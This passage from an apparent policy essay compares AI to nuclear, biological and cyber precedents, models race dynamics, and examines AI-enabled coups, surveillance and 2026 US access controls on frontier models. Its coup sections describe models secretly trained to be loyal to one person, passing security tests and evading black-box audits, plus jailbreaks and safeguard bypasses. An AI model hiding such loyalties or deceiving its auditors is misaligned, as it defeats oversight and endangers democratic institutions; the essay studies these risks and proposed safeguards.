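These are good reasons not to copy the nuclear control system, but they have little bearing on whether states will compete. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, similarly thinks a treaty modeled on the NPT would have limits because AI is easier to replicate, but finds the history of arms racing useful as a "sober warning".

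The low cost of copying an AI model does not make governments want it less, and its large civilian benefits make them want it more. Private companies can sell models to armies. AI development also lacks visible thresholds, which probably makes competition worse. American planners exaggerated the Soviet missile force when they could not count it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is even harder to count than planes or missiles. They expect governments to reach different conclusions about who is ahead, so both sides in a crisis might think they could win.

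In the nuclear race, more weapons added little beyond a certain point, though governments built far past it. Klyman and Piliero say one difference is that the advantages of AI do not level off in this way. If so, a government will find it harder to decide that it has enough.

The warning would not hold if states were not competing, and there is some evidence that they are not. Rendall and colleagues see no clear signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they do not see the secrecy that marked the nuclear race. They also note that the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell some highly capable chips to China, which would be odd in an arms race. But they fear that China will start racing if it comes to believe that the United States already is. The nuclear comparison is therefore a better guide to what governments may do once they consider AI decisive than to what they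 are doing now.

### Hacking tools that leaked from the NSA

Hacking tools resemble a model's weights more closely than a bomb does, because they are also files. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, keeps exploits for its own use. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that experts believed to be the NSA's (Fortune, 2017). The agency did not comment. In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows' network file sharing.

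On May 12 a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread by itself. It was *ransomware*, criminals' usual tool, which locks files until the victim pays. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals canceled thousands of appointments. In June another program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine and paralyzed the shipping company Maersk. The White House later put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers EternalPulsar malware* reports that both programs relied on the leaked tools.

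After learning of the theft, the NSA limited the damage by telling Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft issued a patch a month before the tools appeared online. Security experts told Fortune that the Shadow Brokers and the users who had not installed the patch were more directly to blame than the agency. But a former senior US official said the NSA had "certainly failed to build an environment that protected these extraordinary secrets", according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*.

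Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. If anything, this understates the problem, because the owner of a stolen missile notices that it is gone, and the thief can fire it only once. The NSA still had its tools, while anyone could download the copies and improve them. De Tomas Colatin mentions in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* that someone adapted another of the leaked exploits to work on newer Cisco equipment.

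A frontier model's weights would be harder to steal unnoticed than a small program, because the file is so large. But a leak would also be harder to repair. Microsoft could fix the one flaw that EternalBlue used, whereas no update fixes every flaw that a stolen model might find. Other states also apparently did the worst damage with the tools that escaped from one state. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

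### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons much more secret than the NSA kept its tools, and in this case the danger came from the secrecy. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian drug industry. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider program, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

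The Biological Weapons Convention has no agency to carry out inspections, as Klyman and Piliero note, and a vaccine factory looks much like a factory for germs. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on infected meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues investigated there and reported in *Science* in 1994 that at least 66 people had died. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

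Western governments had suspected a weapons program but learned how large it was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. So for more than fifteen years a major power broke the promise it had made in a treaty it helped to write, and even a deadly accident did not expose the breach.

AI is closer to biology than to uranium in this respect, because outsiders cannot easily distinguish dangerous work from ordinary work. If a few states took custody of dangerous models and promised not to use them for attacks, other states would have little reason to believe them without on-site inspections. Citizens of the states holding the models might be no better informed.

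Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were secretly developing biological weapons too. President Nixon had renounced these weapons in 1969, but Alibek changed his mind only after he toured the American sites in 1991.

### Whether a government takeover would start a race

A US government takeover of a leading AI company could lead to the same kind of mistake. Even if officials wanted only to make the technology safer, China might conclude that the United States was building a weapon.

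In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the fullest argument that a state-led project would be self-defeating. They consider a US attempt to be the first to build *superintelligence*, an AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. A US congressional commission had just recommended a similar effort, modeled on the Manhattan Project, but for AI at about the human level.

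Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence would be a mistake even if we grant its advocates two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require its abilities to grow too fast for rivals to catch up and to be enough to defeat their nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments are rational, understand all this, and care above all about survival.

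But then a rival would see the American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centers before the project was finished, perhaps with conventional weapons or cyberattacks, and hope that the United States would not risk nuclear war by retaliating. If the rival could steal the weights instead, it would have less reason to attack, but the United States would lose its lead.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways out. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might keep the project secret, but the data centers and their power use would probably reveal it. Or the rival might be close enough to expect to win, but then neither side would have time for safety. They add that losing control of a system able to defeat any army would be catastrophic, and that even a controlled one could give its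 controllers too much power at home.

Advocates of racing usually describe the situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence is so dangerous that the game is really a *trust dilemma*, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. They illustrate this with invented payoffs. One state's payoffs are:

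| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better if *q* is more than one ninth, or about 11 percent. With these numbers, even poor inspections could give a state enough confidence in its rival to hold back.

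The conclusion depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is 2 here. If it were 9, the state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back. If it were 12, the state would race no matter how much it trusted its rival, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Researchers at RAND have explored both the dilemma and the possibility of cooperation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon study the dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, and Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared risks could make cooperation possible.

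*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out when each game applies. In its model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which harms its rival just as much. The formulas imply three outcomes for two equally advanced states when the winner gains everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. Both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state does what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, both hold back whatever they expect the other to do. If one state is far ahead, the leader may hold back while the other cuts corners to catch up.

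*The Manhattan Trap* examines a government that is trying to win a race, so it does not show that every government takeover would start one. A takeover could even help, since a government can promise to stop its own project more credibly than it can promise that several companies will stop theirs. But takeovers tend to bring secrecy. If American officials classified the work, China would be less confident that they were holding back, and it might no longer make sense for China to hold back either. A takeover's effect on the risk of a race would therefore depend largely on how much the government let its rivals see.

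### Where the argument is weakest

Katzke and Futerman's argument is weak when a government has a more modest aim, such as finding software flaws, and does not expect its model to let it defeat every other military. Its rivals would then have much less reason to risk a war, and the government would have less to fear from its own model.

Preventive war may be less likely than some think, even over superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss the danger as science fiction until late, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that seems harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

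A government can also have reason to race even if its first priority is survival. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, they will build it. Katzke and Futerman answer that both governments could agree in advance not to build superintelligence, but this again depends on whether they trust each other.

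States are also made up of people and groups with different interests. Roussel and colleagues admit that a US president who faces an election every four years may prefer a quick success to a policy that better serves the country in the long run. The companies involved also have their own interests.

The argument is weakest on verification. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI because the project would need the very largest data centers. They concede in a footnote that this may change if developers can spread training over many sites or need far less computing power. But companies already use very large data centers to train general-purpose models for ordinary customers, and one of those models could turn out to be dangerous, so there may be no separate project for inspectors to find. A government takeover would make the project easier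 to identify. That would help rivals check an agreement if they had one, but it would also show them what to attack if they did not.

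## What a government could do with sole access

In August 1991 the Soviet defense minister, the head of the KGB and several other senior officials detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The Soviet Union had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads, but they were useless against the crowd around the Russian parliament building. The plotters needed soldiers to storm the building, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused. The coup collapsed on its third day.

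A government with sole access to powerful AI could use it for much of the work of repression that now requires people, such as finding out who organized a strike or arresting one person without harming the neighbors. Nuclear weapons cannot do this work. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, doubts that political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he names four tools that autocracies could use against their citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice. A government could also hurt its opponents without weapons by using AI in ordinary administration, for example to deny them permits or select them for tax audits.

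### Orders that people can refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways that governments are restrained by their dependence on police, spies and soldiers. If a government treats them or their communities too badly, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. AI that does their work weakens both restraints, and it may let the government predict protests and stop them before they have any effect.

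This check has mattered in democracies too. In September 1972 President Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of hundreds of supporters of Nixon's opponent, George McGovern. The White House wanted the agency to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and then locked it in a safe. Nixon could have replaced both men, but he would still have needed tax agents willing to carry out the investigations.

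Suppose each person needed for a plan has an independent 1 percent chance of openly refusing or warning the press. If the plan needs 400 people, the chance that none of them does so is about 2 percent. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only 20 people, that chance rises to 82 percent. AI can therefore weaken the check these people provide long before it replaces all of them, and the ruler can pick the remaining 20 for their loyalty.

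Soldiers and officials have never reliably refused to carry out repression. In one week of June 2017, according to leaked Chinese government documents, a police data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. The detentions required many officials, and enough of them took part. Refusal probably protects people whom soldiers and officials see as their own much better than it protects a minority they distrust.

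Rulers also need people to work and pay taxes. Some oil states can pay their armies from exports, so they have less to lose from repression than a government that relies on its citizens' taxes. AI that did most of a country's work could similarly free a ruler from depending on citizens. But Norway has stayed democratic with its oil, probably because its institutions were already strong when it found it.

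### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, is the most detailed account of the danger. They think a very small group, or even one person, could stage a coup in an established democracy using AI that surpasses the best human experts in skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They identify three risk factors.

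The first is an AI workforce that is loyal only to a leader. A head of state could press the armed forces to build drones and robots that obey him even when his orders are illegal. Generals would normally be cautious, but fear of a rival country could make them deploy the machines before anyone had checked whom they obey. The head of state could then use them in a *self-coup*, in which someone already in office seizes more power illegally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that foreign enemies, or people at the companies that build an automated military, could also use it for their own ends. More slowly, AI systems in the civil service could watch the government's critics, censor them and find grounds to prosecute them, until no election could remove the government. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

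The second risk factor is hidden loyalty. Davidson and his co-authors imagine a chief executive whose AI systems do most of the company's research. He secretly tells them to make the next generation of models loyal to him, which then do the same to their successors. The army eventually buys robots that run on these models. The robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup for him.

With exclusive access to a superior model, a few officials or executives could put millions of copies of it to work for themselves. The copies could design weapons without human employees who might raise the alarm, hack robots the army already uses, or search the constitution for loopholes. The group would not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

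A government deliberately creates this third risk when it takes sole custody of a model to keep it from criminals. Davidson et al. therefore advise against a single centralized AI project unless one is needed to reduce other risks. Herd sees advantages in state control, but warns in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* that someone who took over one of only a few very powerful systems might be impossible to remove. Such a seizure of power would count as one catastrophe among others in the residual-risk argument, but its harm would have no obvious end.

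Leaving the models with companies does not remove the danger. Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI projects are as likely to attempt a coup as heads of state and military officials. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a company could also gain political power unintentionally, if a government came to depend on its AI for critical operations. Amodei, who heads an AI company, counts such companies among the risks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But a head of government already has much of the power to command soldiers, tax people and jail them, which an executive would have to acquire.

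Under the proposed safeguards, developers would train models to refuse to help with coups, audit them for hidden loyalties, secure them even against senior executives, and share the most advanced capabilities with several independent parties. Governments would ban partisan uses of their AI, buy military systems from several suppliers, and prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup.

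Trained refusals could be better than human ones, since nobody can bribe a model or threaten its family. A drone that reliably refused to fire on a parliament would protect it better than a frightened conscript would. But a government with its own copy of the model could remove the refusal, so someone else would have to check how the government had changed the model.

### Finding a hidden loyalty

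*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The closest public case is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users noticed that it searched for Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions. xAI said the behavior was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Users could see the searches, so any loyalty was not well hidden.

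*A research agenda for secret loyalties* recounts how Lamerton and Roger (2026) deliberately built better-hidden loyalties by training versions of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to favor a chosen person or group under specific conditions. Auditors with a realistic amount of black-box access, meaning they could only send requests and read the answers, failed to tell these models from normal ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

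These were narrow loyalties in fairly old models, and auditors who can inspect a model's inner workings or its training data may do better. To measure progress, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 test models with hidden behaviors that they do not admit when asked, including secret geopolitical loyalties. For now, if a few weeks of outside testing finds nothing, that is weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty. If a government has sole access and allows no outside testing, the public has even less evidence.

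### Surveillance in 2025 and 2026

Surveillance used to require enormous numbers of people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees to watch some 16 million people. If a person sends and receives 5,000 words a day, an AI model could read all of them for about $12 a year, at RAND's estimate of half a cent per 750 words. Reading the messages of all 340 million people in the United States would cost about $4 billion a year, and the country already spends about $100 billion a year on intelligence. The government would still have to get hold of the messages, which encryption and the law make difficult.

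Some governments are clearly interested in using AI for surveillance. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned ChatGPT accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs and others whom the police considered high-risk. The request is evidence that such a system was planned, but it doesn't show that a working one exists.

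In March 2025, senior US State Department officials described a program that would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, so that the department could cancel their visas. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) says that companies such as Palantir pool Americans' personal data for the federal government, including precise locations that help agencies track people at protests. The title is an advocate's judgment, as Epstein works for the ACLU of Massachusetts, which campaigns against such surveillance. The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) also discusses surveillance with private contractors' products, from Flock's cameras to general-purpose models such as Claude and Grok.

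Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, describes a fictional scenario in which the FBI runs hundreds of fake AI personas that join protesters' private group chats. But he says federal agencies can already legally buy the data that links an anonymous account to a real name. So the United States has much of the technology and data a government would need to track its critics. None of these reports shows that an elected government has used AI to keep itself in office.

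### How far AI could replace people, and who could stop a ruler

Current AI systems mostly help officials and soldiers rather than replace them. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a hostile opinion column, describes GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon announced in December 2025 for more than 3 million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. Its tools help with tasks such as organizing files and conversations from long projects. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade reported attacking Russian positions near Kharkiv with only drones and ground robots, but people controlled them remotely. Arrests still require police officers. A ruler could therefore automate the selection of targets much sooner than the use of force against them.

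Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about rogue AI systems, which would have to win control of an army before they could overthrow a government. His doubts apply less to a president who already commands an army, but they are a good reason to expect gradual abuse of police and tax powers before a sudden robot coup.

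Courts and legislatures can stop an open coup quickly. Late on December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. About two and a half hours later, 190 lawmakers had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag lawmakers out but did not do so. Lawmakers had time to vote partly because soldiers were slow to obey, a delay that loyal machines would remove.

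Administrative abuse takes longer to stop. From 2015 Australia's government used an automated calculation, known as Robodebt, to demand repayments from welfare recipients. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful, but the government dropped it only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case. By then it had made unlawful claims against more than 400,000 people. The software was far cruder than current AI, and the government was not trying to silence anyone.

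Rival companies and open-weight models would limit a ruler's lead. If open models are about half a year behind, an opposition party could soon have a model nearly as good as the government's, which would help it protect its computers and write its campaign material. But even with an equal model, the party would have less power than the government, because it could not demand phone records, open tax files or arrest anyone. Foreign governments might threaten sanctions, though they have often tolerated repression in countries they trade with.

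The ruler might also lose control of the AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that a person who relies on AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use people to keep it in check. A coup could therefore give a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its users never intended, an easy way to take power. This risk should deter a cautious ruler, but it may not deter people who attempt coups, because they have already accepted a high risk of prison or death.

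### An elected government before its next election

A hypothetical country can test the claim that democracies can safely hold sole access to powerful AI. After a cyberattack on the country's hospitals, parliament gives the elected government sole access to the most capable model, two years before the next election. The law is valid and popular. The government promises to use the model to look for foreign agents, but a year later it is using it to ruin the opposition's donors.

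| Months before the election | What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Parliament grants the government sole access | Parliament, by attaching conditions |
| 20 | The interior ministry searches political donors' records for foreign money | An outside auditor who can read the records of use |
| 12 | The tax agency audits 3,000 donors whom the model has selected | The auditor, or tax officials who see the pattern |
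| 9 | Donors sue | Courts, if they can halt the audits at once |
| 0 | The opposition, short of money, loses narrowly | Perhaps a court, if someone can prove what happened |

The model finds a real mistake in each of the 3,000 tax returns, and the tax agency has the legal power to investigate it. The program is still an abuse because nearly all the targets support the opposition. Government supporters have made the same mistakes, but nobody looks for them.

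Without AI, this is Nixon's request to Walters on a larger scale. If an official needs 40 hours to prepare each file, 3,000 files take 120,000 hours, or about 67 officials working for a year. Some would notice that the people named all belonged to the same party. If each official has a 1 percent chance of refusing or telling a reporter, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. If the model prepares the files and five trusted officials sign the letters, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

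The model's safeguards may not help either, because each request looks like ordinary tax work. Voters do not know about the program.

A court would probably act too late. A donor who sues can see only her own file, which contains a real mistake. To prove that the agency singled her out, she needs records showing whom it left alone, and the government can fight her request for them for months. By the time a judge orders their release, the donors have spent their money on lawyers and the election may be over.

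An auditor with access to the full list could find the abuse in a day. If each party's donors made about half of the mistakes worth investigating and the agency chose fairly, a random sample of 20 files would include 19 or more opposition donors about once in 50,000 samples. The auditor would have to look between month 20 and month 12, before the letters go out, and would need the power to suspend the program as well as report on it.

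The auditor must also be someone the government cannot dismiss, so parliament has to create the post when it grants access. If it waits until month 12, the governing party's majority will have little reason to investigate a program that is helping it win. So whether this democracy can safely hold access depends largely on what parliament writes into the law at month 24. If the law leaves out the auditor, the opposition's best hope before the letters go out is one of the five officials who sign them.

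## Governments deciding who gets access in 2026

In 2026 the US government took on much of the power to decide who could use the most capable AI models, although Congress had passed no law setting conditions for it. This began with an executive order that let companies choose whether to cooperate.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2. A few weeks earlier, his administration had pulled a previous version when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026).

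Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the government develops classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and they may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days come before even those partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release.

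The order expressly does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House also denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order could help the regional hospital that did not meet Anthropic's criterion for Project Glasswing. It requires federal cybersecurity officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who would pay for this.

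The NSA's role is harder to defend. If it gets a model 30 days before any browser maker does and uses it to find a serious flaw in a browser, it may keep the flaw secret and use it for spying, as it apparently did with the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models but leaves the details to a framework that the White House has not published.

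Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to make the best models "broadly available" to their staff. The government is therefore a customer for the models it reviews. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about these models could attract hackers.

### The directive against Anthropic

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government sent the company a letter directing it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern behind the directive.

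The directive reached people inside the country because US export law can treat giving a foreigner controlled technology as an export, wherever that person is. An Indian engineer in Seattle lost access just like one in Bangalore. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the directive unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

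Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that a particular export needs a license. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, he cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation that covers exports at risk of reaching foreign military intelligence services. The letter therefore had a basis in law, but Congress wrote that law to keep technology from foreign rivals, and in this case its use also took a commercial product away from Americans.

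According to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. The company had reviewed the method and thought it was narrow. It believed the jailbreak had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check the company's account.

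Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later defended the letter before members of Congress. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House beforehand about the models' safeguards. Kessler would not confirm or deny this but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global. He said it came from evaluating the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the department's testing center, CAISI.

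In late June, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included looking for and addressing security risks. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1.

*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business) quotes Lutnick's withdrawal notice, which cited his bureau's view of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion means a product reaching someone who is not supposed to have it. Lutnick also said publicly that the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). That condition is much vaguer than fixing a jailbreak, because a developer can test whether a jailbreak still works but cannot easily tell when a model is sufficiently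 aligned with a country's interests.

### GPT-5.6 and the lists of partners

On June 26, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI gave a small group of partners a preview of its new model, GPT-5.6. The company said it was limiting the launch at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

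The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, uses these events as its main evidence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Under *de facto licensing*, companies wait for government approval before release although no law requires it. The Center argues that what happened to Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer.

OpenAI may have agreed to limit the launch both because the request was sensible and because it had seen what happened to another company. A restaurant owner might have the same two motives if a health inspector closed the restaurant next door without warning and, two weeks later, asked him to serve only invited guests for a while. Altman's message at least makes clear that OpenAI would not have limited the launch on its own.

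In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were now deciding which organizations could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the companies needed government approval for their lists of partners in Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House responded that participation was voluntary, which could be legally true even if no company dared to refuse.

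Anthropic's October rules partly support CNBC's report, but they involve the government only in decisions on the highest tier. Officials either never controlled the whole list or had given up some of that control by the autumn.

The term "de facto licensing" fits GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI waited almost two weeks for an approval no law required. Other cases are weaker evidence. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but a company can share a model without waiting for permission. One clear case doesn't prove that a permanent system exists. But a government that has shut down one product overnight may rarely need to do it again, because other developers will ask first.

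### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A White House official said they had finished by the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On August 4 officials reviewed the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but they did not plan to publish it, as Forlini reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

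*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) states that the tests and the threshold for a covered model are classified, but the framework itself is not. So the White House could publish the framework without revealing the tests.

Most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they described a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition. During the government's 30 days, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. These are sensible precautions against theft. But several officials from different parts of the administration would conduct the review, which could make it hard to know whom to blame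 for a bad decision.

Excluding open models from the review gives developers an incentive to publish their models' weights, the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Few companies would give away their best model to avoid a 30-day review, so the exclusion may not matter much for the leading American developers, but it matters more for a smaller company that planned to publish its weights anyway.

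Secrecy also helps the largest developers, who know what officials will ask for. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview of the framework. In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations had already objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

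The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). It was apparently still unpublished in early December.

### The government's testing center

If the public cannot see the rules, it depends more on the people who do the testing. In the Commerce Department, the center Kessler had pointed to does this testing. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

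Two former government officials told the Associated Press in November that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The center had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its annual budget is about $10 million, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling in since.

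The center's test results now matter to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which the president likes better than others. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a result, and some people think closer ties to it could bring the center more money and attention. But suppose the center's staff find that a favored company's model is as dangerous as the one the government suspended in June. Officials would have to explain why they treat the two models differently if the staff published the finding, but could ignore it if the staff told only the White House.

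The center's silence also leaves the June dispute unresolved. Anthropic claimed that other public models could find the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5. The center could check this by giving each model the same software to examine and publishing how many serious flaws each one found. It had recently published a similar comparison for GLM-5.2.

### The five tests

The US government does badly on the first test, which is whether the rule is public. The president published his order, but not the threshold for a covered model, the framework or the criteria for trusted partners. Practice has also differed from the published rule, since the order disclaims any licensing requirement but OpenAI still waited for approval. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew the NSA's tests could train their models to do well or badly on them, but this doesn't justify hiding the criteria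 for access. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, both tell applicants what evidence to provide.

The government gave reasons for some of its decisions, but they lacked detail and mostly came late. The letter to Anthropic did not explain the security concern, which the company would have needed to know to fix the problem. Kessler's later answers to Congress count in the government's favor, because he defended the decision to people who could question him. An organization that officials leave off a list of trusted partners may not even know that they made a decision about it.

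Independent review is even weaker. The June order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies, though companies can still challenge them as unconstitutional. And if officials merely ask a company to delay a launch, there may be no formal decision to challenge. A voluntary scheme lets a company lawfully say no, but a licensing law would normally give a company that was denied a license a written decision it could take to court.

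The government does best on removability. Americans can vote for a different party in 2028, while they have no vote on who runs Anthropic or OpenAI. But voters had not seen the framework when they elected a new Congress on November 3, so they could not judge how well their representatives had supervised it. They also have only very indirect control over the director of the NSA, who decides which models are covered.

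The directive was weakest in its regard for outsiders. It restricted access by nationality, so it treated a nurse in Toronto the same as a foreign spy. Nobody asked foreign users for their views beforehand or gave them a way to object afterward. Lifting the controls restored their access but did not protect them from another directive. The framework also leaves it unclear whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner.

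### A justified restriction and an unjustified procedure

These results concern the government's right to decide, not whether its decisions were good. The June directive could have been a good decision reached through a bad process.

The government faced a real threat. Almost anyone could now use a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, protected mainly by safeguards that the UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards bypassing. If officials thought they had a way to bypass them that worked, they could not wait months for Congress. Users would lose access to one company's newest models for a few weeks if the suspension proved to be a mistake, but if the threat was real and officials did nothing, criminals could have time to break into hospitals.

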